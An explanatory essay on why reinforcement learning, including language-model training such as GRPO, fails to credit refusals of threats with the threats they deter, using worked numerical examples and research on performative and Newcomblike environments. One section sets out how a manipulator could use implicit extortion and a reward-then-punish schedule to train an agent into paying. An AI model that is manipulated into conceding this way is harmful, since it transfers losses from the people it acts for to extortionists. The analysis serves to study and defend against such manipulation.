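# Why reinforcement learning fails to credit a refused threat with the threats it prevents

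## How can refusing a threat pay off outside the episode in which it is refused?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Researchers have used it to build programs that play games, drive cars and control robots, and AI developers now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

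A program that acts for someone may be threatened with damage unless it hands over money or information. Giving in often does less harm at the time, but it shows the threatener and anyone watching that threats work on this target. A target known for refusing may face fewer demands later, so refusing can be worse in one encounter but better over many. Reinforcement learning in its usual form counts the immediate loss but not the later benefit, because it divides experience into separate episodes and scores each one alone.

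### Episodes, returns and credit

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, including any person who might threaten it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number and can be negative. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each possible action in each state, and learning means changing this policy.

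Many tasks fall naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each episode, the environment resets to a standard starting state or to one drawn from a standard distribution. Sutton and Barto write that the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended". The agent, however, keeps its policy from one episode to the next.

The agent tries to maximize its return on average. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, up to the end of the episode. Often a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the action counts for about 39% as much as an immediate one. Even with γ at 1, which weights every reward in the episode equally, the return includes no rewards from after the episode ends. Sutton and Barto treat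 the end as a state that the agent never leaves and in which every further reward is zero.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. This is hard even within a single game of chess, where the winning move may have come forty moves before the win.

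For a language model, the length of an episode depends on the kind of training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for these models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and separates two main settings. In reasoning training, an episode is one response to one prompt, often a maths problem. The response may run to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an easy problem and past 30,000 for a hard competition problem. The only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct. In agentic training, the model works through a task over many turns, browsing the web or running code, and the environment responds after each turn. These episodes take 10 to 100 turns or more; in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward still usually comes once, at the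 end, for success or failure.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, has the model answer the same prompt several times and credits each answer with the gap between its reward and the group's average. Each answer is a separate episode. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a single wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Most methods in Zhang's survey try to improve on this by identifying which token, step or turn earned the reward, but they still usually divide up the reward of a single episode.

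Suppose a threat reaches an agent at turn 12 of a 40-turn task. The agent's answer can affect the score over the remaining 28 turns. The next threat will probably come in a different task, perhaps to another copy of the same model, and nothing that happens there counts toward the first task's return.

### What separates a threat from bad weather

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of an AI agent that makes some of Bob's decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. Bob loses the market if the agent gives in, but if it refuses, Alice may waste her money just to make things worse for him. They mention committing the agent never to give in as one known defence, but they propose deflecting the threat onto something Bob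 doesn't care about.

This is a threat because Alice has no interest in the advertisements for their own sake. If they paid for themselves by winning her customers, she would run them anyway, and Bob would be facing ordinary competition. A threat here means a demand backed by harm that the threatener would not otherwise do, made because the threatener expects the target to yield. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments isn't making a threat in this sense, however menacing its letters are, because repossession gets the bank its money back whether or not such letters ever frighten anyone into paying.

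One could reasonably object to drawing this line at all. People pay $5 for a hamburger, or $60 to a stranger who has put a lock on their storage unit, only if paying leaves them better off than not paying. Similarly, they carry an umbrella because it is a smaller nuisance than getting wet later. If the lock counts as a threat, it is unclear why rain doesn't.

The objection is right about the payoffs at that moment. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, makes much the same point, that extortion is equivalent in its payoffs to bargaining over the gains from a trade. The difference lies in how the situation came about. Rain is just as likely whether or not people carry umbrellas, but somebody put the lock on the storage unit because they expected its owner to pay. If the whole town refused to pay, there would probably be fewer locks.

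The essay separates trade from extortion by a "default option", roughly what each side would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to leave the target worse off. The default can be hard to identify. For example, a barista who takes less care over the coffee of people who don't tip could be withholding a favour or making a threat. A rougher test, whether the target would want a reputation for paying, often works better. Someone known for buying hamburgers will get more offers of hamburgers, which is fine, but someone known for paying to have locks removed will get more locks.

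This is a problem for a learner that trains one episode at a time, because its score includes only the payoffs at that moment. In both cases it learns that a small loss prevents a large one.

### A worked example

To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose an episode contains at most one threat. The agent loses 100 if it concedes, 150 if it refuses, and nothing if it isn't threatened. Let p be the concession probability, meaning the probability that the policy gives in to a threat. Then the agent loses an average of 100p + 150(1 − p) = 150 − 50p per threat.

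The threat rate, λ(p), is the probability that an episode contains a threat, given how often the policy concedes. Take it to be

λ(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

An agent that always refuses meets a threat in 10% of its episodes, and one that always concedes meets a threat in 90%. This formula is an assumption made for illustration. It is not an estimate of how real threateners behave, and the size of the result depends heavily on it. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected loss per episode:

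L(p) = λ(p)(150 − 50p).

| Policy | Threats per 100 episodes | Average loss per threat | Expected loss per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuse (p = 0) | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| Concede half the time (p = 0.5) | 50 | 125 | 62.5 |
| Always concede (p = 1) | 90 | 100 | 90 |

Always conceding loses six times as much as always refusing. The total loss, L(p) = 15 + 115p − 40p², rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, so any cut in the concession probability p lowers it. Yet in every episode that contains a threat, conceding loses 50 less than refusing, whatever the policy does elsewhere.

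Over 100 episodes, the refusing agent faces 10 threats and loses 50 more on each than it would have by conceding, for a total of 500. It also avoids 80 threats that would have cost a conceding agent 100 each, or 8,000 in total. This 8,000 is the deterrence benefit, the loss avoided because refusals lower the threat rate, and the net gain is 7,500. Because an episode can contain only one threat, the entire deterrence benefit falls in episodes with no threat, rather than in those where the agent refused one.

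Refusal doesn't win automatically. Always refusing costs 150 × λ(0) per episode and always conceding costs 100 × λ(1), so refusing is the better of the two only if

λ(0)/λ(1) < 100/150 = 2/3.

Refusing is the better policy only if it prevents more than a third of the threats that a conceding agent would receive. In the example, it prevents eight-ninths of them. If refusing had lowered the threat rate only from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent would lose 90 per episode under either policy. At a rate of 0.7, refusing would be worse, with a loss of 105.

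### What deterrence needs

The formula for λ(p) depends on how other people behave. The threat rate falls when the agent refuses only if threateners learn how the policy behaves, respond to what they learn, and lose something by carrying out their threats.

The threatener's cost of carrying out a threat is the easiest of these factors to put in numbers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* opens with an example in which another Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob concedes with probability p, and Alice always presses the button when he refuses, she expects to make 1,000p − 500(1 − p). That is positive only when p is above 1/3, so threatening Bob is not worthwhile if he concedes less often than that. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money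 and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to use it in reply, Alice's cost of carrying out the threat rises to $2,500, and the threat pays only if he concedes more than about 71% of the time. If pressing the button cost Alice nothing, any chance of a concession would make the threat worth trying, and she would have no reason to stop even if Bob never conceded. Carrying out a threat can also benefit the threatener. The essay points out that a mafia member might gain respect by doing so, and such a threatener may not mind a refusal at all.

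For a refusal to deter later threats, threateners also have to know that they are dealing with someone who refuses. They can learn this from past dealings or from a public promise. The essay's example is the stated United States policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands, though whether such policies work is an empirical question. A language model is unusual because many copies of it run the same policy, so anyone who sees one copy refuse learns something about all of them. The copy that refuses suffers the consequences, and the other copies get most of the benefit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes resistance to extortion among separate agents as a public goods problem, in which each agent would prefer that the others do the resisting. Copies of one model don't have conflicting interests of this kind, but training that scores each copy's episode separately recreates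 the problem.

Refusing threats can affect the threat rate in other episodes in two ways, even when the environment resets between them. First, a simulated task can start afresh while the people or programs on the other side of it remember what happened. Second, a threatener with no memory of earlier episodes might know what to expect because it has read about the policy or tried out a copy of the model. The starting situation then depends on the policy, though not on how the previous episode ended. An environment like this is called policy-dependent, because what happens in it depends on the agent's whole policy as well as on the action it takes. The worked example has this form, since λ is a function of p and not of the last episode's result.

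The assumption that threateners adapt to the target is the most open to dispute, because the target might adapt to the threatener instead. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution to this problem, even for two agents who can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the target won't give in, and so make no threat. But it is about as plausible that the threatener binds itself to follow through, and the target sees this and gives in. The worked example avoids the problem by assuming that the policy comes first and threateners react to it. That seems reasonable for a widely deployed model whose habits many strangers can observe, but not for a single determined opponent who has committed in advance.

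Under those assumptions, the formula can be read as describing three kinds of episode. In 10 of every 100 episodes, somebody makes a threat regardless of the agent's policy, because they know nothing about it or don't care. In 80, there is a potential threatener like Alice, who makes a threat only if the agent concedes more often than her break-even point, and these break-even points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the remaining 10, there is no potential threatener. The probability of a threat is therefore 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that the agent concedes.

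Refusing a threat has a benefit outside the episode only if threateners respond to how the agent behaves. If the threat rate were 0.5 whatever the agent did, the agent would lose 75 per episode on average by refusing and 50 by conceding, so training would be right to teach it to concede.

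## Why does the standard training update leave out the threats a refusal prevents?

In the worked example, the concession probability p affects the agent's loss in two ways. It determines the average loss per threat, 150 − 50p, and how often threats come, λ(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. A standard training update accounts for how a change in p would alter the loss per threat, but treats the number of threats as fixed.

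### The two terms of the gradient

Training changes a policy by adjusting a list of numbers, θ, which for a language model are its weights. Each episode opens in some situation s with probability μ(s), and from there the policy earns an expected return V(s). The expected return per episode, J, is the average over these situations:

J = Σ μ(s) V(s).

In a policy-dependent environment, θ affects μ as well as V. The gradient, written ∇, is the rate at which a quantity changes as θ changes, and the product rule gives

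∇J = Σ μ(s) ∇V(s) + Σ V(s) ∇μ(s).

The sum containing ∇V, which we call the response term, measures whether the policy gets better at handling the situations it already meets. The sum containing ∇μ measures whether the policy starts to meet a better mix of situations. We call it the threat-rate term because the situations here differ only in whether there is a threat.

An episode without a threat loses nothing, so in the worked example only the threatened episodes count. With p in place of θ, and losses instead of returns, the slope is

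L′(p) = −50 λ(p) + 0.8(150 − 50p).

A negative slope means that conceding more would reduce the loss. At p = 0.5, half of all episodes contain a threat, and the average loss per threat is 125. The response term is −50 × 0.5 = −25 and the threat-rate term is 0.8 × 125 = +100, so the true slope is +75.

If p rises by one percentage point, then over 100 episodes the agent concedes to an average of 0.5 more of the 50 threats it would have faced anyway, for a gain of 25. But it also receives 0.8 more threats, for a loss of about 100. The response term includes only the gain of 25, so a learner that follows only that term will raise p and lose about 75 overall.

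| Concession probability | Response term | Threat-rate term | True slope of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0 | −5 | +120 | +115 |
| p = 0.5 | −25 | +100 | +75 |
| p = 1 | −45 | +80 | +35 |

At every value of p, the response term favours conceding, while the true slope favours refusing. The response term gets stronger as the agent concedes more, because more threats arrive and each is another chance to save 50 by conceding.

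*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) separates the two effects by labelling the value of a policy with both the policy that acts and the policy to which the environment has responded. In the worked example, let p be the concession probability the agent uses and q the one threateners expect. The loss is then λ(q)(150 − 50p). Ordinary training varies p and holds q fixed, which gives the slope −50λ(q). But q follows p, because threateners find out how the agent behaves. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) describes a comparison with this kind of restriction, in which the alternative policy "does not receive its own performative effect".

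### What the policy gradient theorem holds fixed

GRPO and many other training algorithms are policy-gradient methods. They estimate ∇J from sampled episodes and move θ a small step in the direction that raises J. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) showed in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* how to write the gradient in a form an agent can estimate from its own experience.

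The threat-rate term disappears in one step of the derivation, which starts from the probability of a whole episode:

ρ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ is the probability of the starting state, π is the probability that the policy takes an action, and P is the probability that the environment moves to a particular next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating that sum with respect to θ removes every term that doesn't depend on θ. The theorem assumes that ρ and P don't depend on θ, so their terms drop out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the transition probabilities strongly affect which episodes occur but drop out because they don't contain the policy's parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement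 Learning* (2024) defines the objective as the expected return from a start state drawn from a distribution that doesn't contain θ. The remaining gradient is an average, over sampled episodes, of ∇log π for each action multiplied by the return credited to that action.

If the environment is fixed, the theorem is exact, and the agent can learn without knowing how the world works. The theorem counts the policy's effects on later situations when they pass through the agent's actions. If conceding at turn 12 brings a second demand at turn 20, the loss at turn 20 is part of the return credited to the concession. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains informally that everything except the policy is treated as a constant, including how often the agent visits each state. Taken literally, that is too strong, because it would rule out such effects. The theorem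 misses only effects that don't pass through the agent's actions, as when a threatener decides whether to make a threat after hearing what the policy is like.

In the worked example, a sampled update leaves out the threats that refusals prevent. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes at p = 0.5 contain a threat, and the agent concedes to 25 threats and refuses 25. With p itself as the parameter, ∇log π is 1/p = 2 for a concession and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for a refusal. Each concession has a loss of 100 and contributes 2 × 100 = 200 to the estimated slope of the loss. Each refusal has a loss of 150 and contributes −2 × 150 = −300. The total is −2,500, or −25 per episode, which equals the response term alone. A larger sample would only make the estimate of −25 more precise.

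The 50 quiet episodes contribute nothing to the update, since the agent never had to choose between conceding and refusing. Yet the benefit of deterrence falls in these episodes. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners turn feedback into improvements, helps to explain why a policy gradient can't register this benefit. It describes the method as associating each reward with the actions that came before it, on the assumption that future actions are never responsible for past rewards. Deterrence doesn't fit this pattern, because a threatener stays away in response to a refusal that would have come later and that the agent now never has to make.

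### The reset, the discount and the fixed draw

An agent can learn to refuse threats through reinforcement learning if the consequences arrive soon enough. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that an episode contains two encounters with the same threatener, who makes a threat the first time and remembers the answer. The probability of a second threat is 0.9 if the agent conceded and 0.1 if it refused. These are the threat rates for always conceding and always refusing in the running example. If the second threat comes, the agent still concedes half the time and loses 125 on average.

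Conceding to the first threat then costs 100 + 0.9 × 125 = 212.5, and refusing it costs 150 + 0.1 × 125 = 162.5. The losses from both threats fall in the same episode, so with γ = 1 the ordinary return credits the refusal with the 100 it saves later. Training will therefore lower the probability of conceding to the first threat. It won't do so for the second threat, because the episode ends there and conceding again costs 50 less than refusing.

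There are three ways to break this, and any one of them is enough to make conceding look better.

| Set-up | Loss credited to conceding | Loss credited to refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same episode, γ = 1, threatener reacts to the answer | 212.5 | 162.5 |
| As above, but with a reset between the encounters | 100 | 150 |
| As in the top row, but with γ = 0.9 and 40 steps between the encounters | 101.7 | 150.2 |
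| As in the top row, but the threatener reacts to the policy, not to the answer | 162.5 | 212.5 |

The reset removes the later loss from the sum. Training instead counts that loss against whatever the agent does in the next episode, so the concession that led to the second threat is not penalized for it.

Discounting reduces the weight of the later loss but doesn't remove it from the sum. With γ at 0.9, a loss 40 steps away has about 1.5% of its full weight, so the saving of 100 counts as about 1.5, against an immediate loss of 50. Even if the refusal prevented a similar loss every 40 steps forever, the discounted total would still be about 1.5. The size of the reduction depends on the delay and on γ. At γ = 0.99, the same saving would count as about 67, which is enough to make refusing worthwhile.

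Misusing a discount can also distort how the update credits actions within an episode. The policy gradient for a discounted return from the start of an episode includes a factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to actions taken at later steps t. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) shows that an update without this factor still captures how the policy changes the value of each state, but doesn't properly account for how it changes which states the agent reaches. When γ is 1, the factor is always 1, so omitting it makes no difference.

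The bottom row of the table is the running example, in which the threatener looks at p instead of the last answer. At p = 0.5, the second threat has a probability of 0.5 whether the agent has just conceded or refused. The update compares what follows one action with what follows another, and here the same thing follows both, so the sum shows no benefit from refusing even though it includes every reward at full weight.

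The threat rate in this case changes only when p does, and p changes only from one update to the next. Suppose an update raises p from 0.5 to 0.6. In the next batch, 58% of episodes contain a threat, and the algorithm treats the episodes as independent draws from a distribution with a fixed 58% threat rate. The response term is now −29, so the push towards conceding is stronger than before.

Setting γ to 1 fixes only the discounting, not the resets or a threatener who reacts to the policy. The running example has both problems, so removing the resets wouldn't be enough either. If all its episodes were joined into one long stream, the next threat would still be as likely after a concession as after a refusal, because the threatener reacts to the policy.

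### Why value functions and planners have the same gap

Many algorithms also train a critic, or value function, to estimate the agent's expected return from each state. A critic might capture deterrence, since it can account for consequences long before they arrive. *The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that access to the true expected value would solve credit assignment, because an action was good if the expected value rises after it and bad if the expected value falls.

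Suppose the critic is exact at p = 0.5. Before the episode, its estimate of the expected return is −62.5. When a threat arrives, the estimate falls to −125. It then rises to −100 if the agent concedes and falls to −150 if the agent refuses. The update therefore credits conceding with 25 and penalizes refusing by 25. Using these figures in place of the raw losses gives the same slope as before, −25, with less noise.

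The estimate changed most when the threat arrived, falling from −62.5 to −125. The agent had not yet acted in that episode, so there was no action to attribute the drop to. The critic's feedback covers only how well each answer turned out, given that a threat had already arrived.

The critic's estimates do eventually reflect the benefit of refusing. If p somehow fell from 0.5 to 0.1, threats would become rarer, and once the critic had adjusted, its estimate for the start of an episode would rise from −62.5 to −26.1. But this estimate is the same for every episode, whatever the agent goes on to do in it, so the update doesn't credit the improvement to refusals. To credit them, a critic would need to estimate how the value of the starting state changes with the policy, which means learning something like λ(p).

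One might expect a model-based agent to do better, because it learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes learning a model, and using it to work out which actions caused which rewards, as the main alternative to cutting experience into episodes. The essay compares this to a company whose managers understand the business well enough to trace low profits to weak sales or high production costs.

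A model helps only if it represents how the agent's policy affects the frequency of threats. For example, a planner might receive a threat and know that half of all episodes contain one. It predicts a loss of 100 from conceding and 150 from refusing, and it predicts that half of future episodes will contain a threat in either case. These predictions are correct for a single answer, which doesn't change the frequency of threats. The planner therefore concedes, for the same reason as the learner without a model.

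To credit a refusal with the threats it prevents, the planner would have to compare whole policies instead of actions. That requires a model of how threateners respond to policies, which the planner can't learn from the outcomes of its own actions, however much data it has. It would need data on how the threat rate differs between policies.

### The performative policy gradient

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes a form of the missing term. The paper studies environments that depend on the policy, which it calls performative. Its introductory example is a bank whose loan decisions affect the finances of the population it lends to, and so the credit scores of future applicants. A bank that ignores this effect chooses a different approval threshold and earns less on average than one that accounts for it.

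The theorem adds two terms to the usual policy gradient. One is the effect of the policy on the rewards, which is zero in the running example because the costs of conceding and refusing are fixed. The other is ∇log P, the effect of the policy on the environment's transition probabilities, which the standard derivation omits. The theorem also keeps the distribution of starting states fixed, so the running example needs a small change. Every episode now starts in the same neutral state, and the first transition leads to a threat with probability λ(p).

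In the 100 episodes at p = 0.5, ∇log P is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for an episode with a threat and −1.6 for one without. The 50 episodes with a threat contribute an average of 1.6 × 125 = 200 each, and the other 50 contribute nothing because their loss is zero. The total is 10,000, or 100 per episode, which is the threat-rate term. Adding the −25 from the agent's own actions gives the true slope of 75.

The theorem as printed has a flaw that would undo this. It multiplies ∇log P by the advantage of the action just taken, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average. An exact advantage is an average over the possible next states, so it has the same value whether or not a threat follows. The contributions of +1.6 and −1.6 then cancel, and the term vanishes. The multiplier should be the value of the state that actually comes next. The paper's algorithm, PePG, avoids the problem in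 practice because it uses sampled returns, which depend on what came next.

A lemma in the paper about the difference between two policies does count the prevented threats. In the running example, it splits the gain from switching to always refusing into two parts. At p = 0.5 the agent loses 62.5 per episode. If it refused every threat while threateners carried on as before, it would lose 75, which is 12.5 worse. Once the threat rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss drops from 75 to 15, a gain of 60. The net gain is 47.5. Earlier methods for environments that respond to the agent's policy aim for performatively stable policies, which are optimal in the environment they produce. These methods count only the 12.5 loss.

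Basu and colleagues compared PePG with two of those earlier methods, RPO-FS and MDRR, on a gridworld, a simple simulated task in which an agent moves around a grid. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, PePG reached an average return of about 18, or about 11 with an added bonus for random behaviour. RPO-FS stayed near 0, and MDRR made no notable improvement. Basu and colleagues describe the gridworld as the only benchmark currently available for algorithms of this type, so there is little evidence about how PePG would do on other tasks, and none about how it would handle threats.

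The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and an environment that responds smoothly to the policy. Even then, for the family of environments analysed in most detail, it allows a shortfall of up to R/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn in total, where R is the largest possible reward per step.

PePG also needs ∇log P as an input. This is easy to supply in the running example, because the formula for λ(p) is an assumption with its slope set to 0.8. A developer training a real model wouldn't know how much the threat rate rises when the model concedes slightly more often.

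Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient without a formula by trying slightly different policies and comparing the total returns. In the running example, a developer could run the agent at p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 and find average losses of 61.746 and 63.246. The developer could then divide the difference of 1.5 by 0.02 to get a slope of 75 without knowing λ.

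This would take many episodes, though. The loss has a standard deviation of about 65 across episodes, so a difference of 1.5 would be two standard errors from zero only after around 15,000 episodes at each setting. Threateners would also need time to notice each change. The convergence proof requires smoothness, a minimum frequency of visits to every state, and a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the environment's response. The resulting policies give every action some minimum probability, so an agent trained this way would continue to concede occasionally.

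Smoothness may be the hardest of these assumptions to defend for threats. Mandal points out that such conditions are difficult to verify, and that other agents' behaviour often changes in jumps when they choose their best response to a policy. The running example is smooth only because the threateners' break-even points are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose instead that every potential threatener had the same break-even point as the Alice with the $500 button, who makes a threat only if Bob concedes more than a third of the time. The threat rate would be 0.1 for any p below 1/3 and 0.9 for any p above it. At p = 0.5, a small change in p wouldn't affect the threat rate, so the threat-rate term would be zero and the true slope would be −45. Even a learner with the full gradient would then move towards always conceding and lose 90 per episode, though it could lose only 15 by always refusing.

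## Do agents trained this way end up giving in?

In the running example, a learner that follows only the response term ends up always conceding, and loses 90 per episode instead of 15. Someone who knew how the learner trains could cause this deliberately, without making an explicit threat.

### Extortion without a stated threat

Suppose a manipulator asks a program for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day it doesn't pay. The request doesn't mention the attacks. A person would soon recognize this as extortion, but a reinforcement learner just gets a lower score on the days it doesn't pay, so it learns to pay. This is usually called implicit extortion.

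In the running example, the learner either pays $100 or suffers an attack that does $150 of harm. If each attack costs the manipulator $500, the manipulator can still profit, because it rarely has to attack. Once the learner has learned to pay, it refuses only when it explores, that is, when it tries an action other than the one it currently rates best. If it explores 10% of the time, it pays nine out of ten demands on average and refuses one. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on the one attack and ends up $400 ahead.

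With these costs, the manipulator breaks even if the learner refuses one demand in six. If the learner explores by refusing 10% of demands, the manipulator makes an average of $40 per demand. Few organizations would explore even that often when making important decisions. At 1%, the manipulator makes $94 per demand. A learner that explores less to avoid serious mistakes is therefore more profitable to extort.

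The attacks could also be smaller, because any harm above $100 makes paying look better than refusing. As a rough rule, extortion can be profitable if the manipulator's gain per dollar the target gives up (here 1), multiplied by the harm done per dollar spent on attacks (here 0.3), is larger than the exploration rate.

This arithmetic applies to a learner that already pays. Early in training, the learner seldom pays, so punishing every refusal would be expensive. The manipulator can avoid most of that expense by starting with rewards. For example, it might send back $20 for every $10 it receives, reduce the reward as the habit forms, and start punishing refusals only once they are rare.

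| Stage | Result if the learner pays $10 | Result if it doesn't pay | Advantage of paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of $20 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward of $10, harm of $10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| No reward, harm of $20 | −10 | −20 | 10 |

The advantage of paying is the same at every stage, so the training signal doesn't change as a profitable trade turns into extortion.

A defence that treats threats differently from other losses has to recognize them first, which can be hard when the extortion is implicit. If a smear campaign follows every change a company makes to its product, the company may reasonably conclude that its customers dislike change. A target that did recognize the pattern would have a reason to avoid a reputation for giving in, because manipulators choose targets by their past behaviour. But refusals take longer to deter manipulators than a learner takes to change its policy,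 so the learner may have stopped refusing well before then.

### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments in which both the next state and the reward can depend directly on the agent's policy, which they call Newcomblike decision processes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, they worked out which policies a large class of learners can end up with in these environments.

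Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose a developer randomly has the car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving will probably do better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if every car of this type always drives carefully, other drivers find out and cut it off more often. Journeys then get longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

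The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Someone who can predict your choice has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more, yet people who take only the closed box leave richer. Conceding to a threat resembles taking both boxes, because it saves 50 once the threat has arrived, but an agent disposed to concede gets more threats.

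Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the return that will follow each action in each state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their results depend on whether a policy is ratifiable, a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available in the environment that the policy itself produces. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes are equally good in that environment, even if an action it never takes would be better. Any policy that always does the same thing is therefore weakly ratifiable.

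In the running example, conceding leads to a lower loss than refusing, whatever threateners expect the agent to do. Always conceding is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it has the highest loss in the table.

| Policy | Strongly ratifiable? | Weakly ratifiable? | Expected loss per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuse (p = 0) | No | Yes | 15 |
| Concede half the time (p = 0.5) | No | No | 62.5 |
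| Always concede (p = 1) | Yes | Yes | 90 |

The main theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses the action with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these conditions, any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Bell and colleagues show that common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. If the estimates are accurate only for actions that the learner keeps trying, the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability.

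Suppose the learner starts out refusing and explores 10% of the time, so p is 0.1 and 18% of episodes contain a threat. Over 1,000 episodes it receives 180 threats, refuses about 162 and concedes to about 18. It learns that it loses 150 when it refuses and 100 when it concedes, so it switches to conceding. Now p is 0.9 and threats arrive in 82% of episodes, so the average loss rises from 26.1 to 86.1. Its estimates don't change, because the loss from each response is the same as before, so it has no reason to switch back.

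Ratifiable policies can be good. Against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, the best rock-paper-scissors policy is to choose each move with probability one third, and some value-based learners learn this. Bell and colleagues prove that an environment that responds continuously to the policy always has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, though, the only such policy is to take both boxes.

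An agent that scores whole policies can avoid this if it knows how the environment responds to them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that calculates the expected reward of each candidate policy and picks the best. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the other, it takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the right threshold. However, Aryal and colleagues give the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't have to learn them. The equivalent in the running example would be telling the agent the formula for λ(p).

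Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods, including those used to train language models. In the running example, the response term favours conceding at every value of p, so we don't need a general theorem for that case.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

Mandal and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a policy performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it does best after the environment has responded to each policy. In the running example, always conceding is stable and always refusing is optimal.

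A stable policy and the best policy can differ even in simple cases. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b, where θ is the probability of choosing a. The reward for a is 1/2 − kθ and the reward for b is 1/2 + kθ, with k a small positive number. Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Choosing a with probability 1/4 earns an average of 1/2 + k/8, because it raises the reward for b, which the agent chooses the rest of the time. But b would then give a higher reward than a, so the agent would have an incentive to stop choosing a.

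The natural way to deal with a changing environment is to deploy a policy, wait for people to react, train the best policy for the new conditions, and repeat. Mandal and colleagues prove that this retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly to policy changes and training includes a large enough regularizer, a penalty that discourages concentrating probability on a few actions.

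In the running example, one round of retraining is enough to make the agent give in. A developer deploys an agent that always refuses, and finds threats in 10% of episodes. At that rate, the best policy is to concede, since that loses 10 per episode instead of 15. But once the conceding agent is deployed, threats arrive in 90% of episodes and the loss is 90 per episode. Conceding is still the best policy on the new data, so retraining again doesn't change it. A regularizer can keep p, the probability of conceding, somewhat below 1, but it only pulls the agent towards conceding half the time. Even a very strong one therefore leaves p at 0.5 or above and the loss at 62.5 or more.

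Chen and Huang note that the gap between stable and optimal policies can be a positive constant, which more training doesn't close. They add that an optimal policy must be a stationary point of the true objective, meaning that no small change to it would help, but a stable policy needn't be. For example, when the agent always concedes (p = 1), the true slope of the loss is +35, so conceding slightly less often would reduce the loss. Retraining never tests this by conceding less often and waiting to see how threateners respond.

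### Extortion within a single episode

Through in-context learning, a language model can adapt to what it has seen so far in a conversation or task without any change to its weights. This may make it possible to extort a model that has finished training.

Most experiments on this use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version discussed here, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting is always better in a single round, but over many rounds each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

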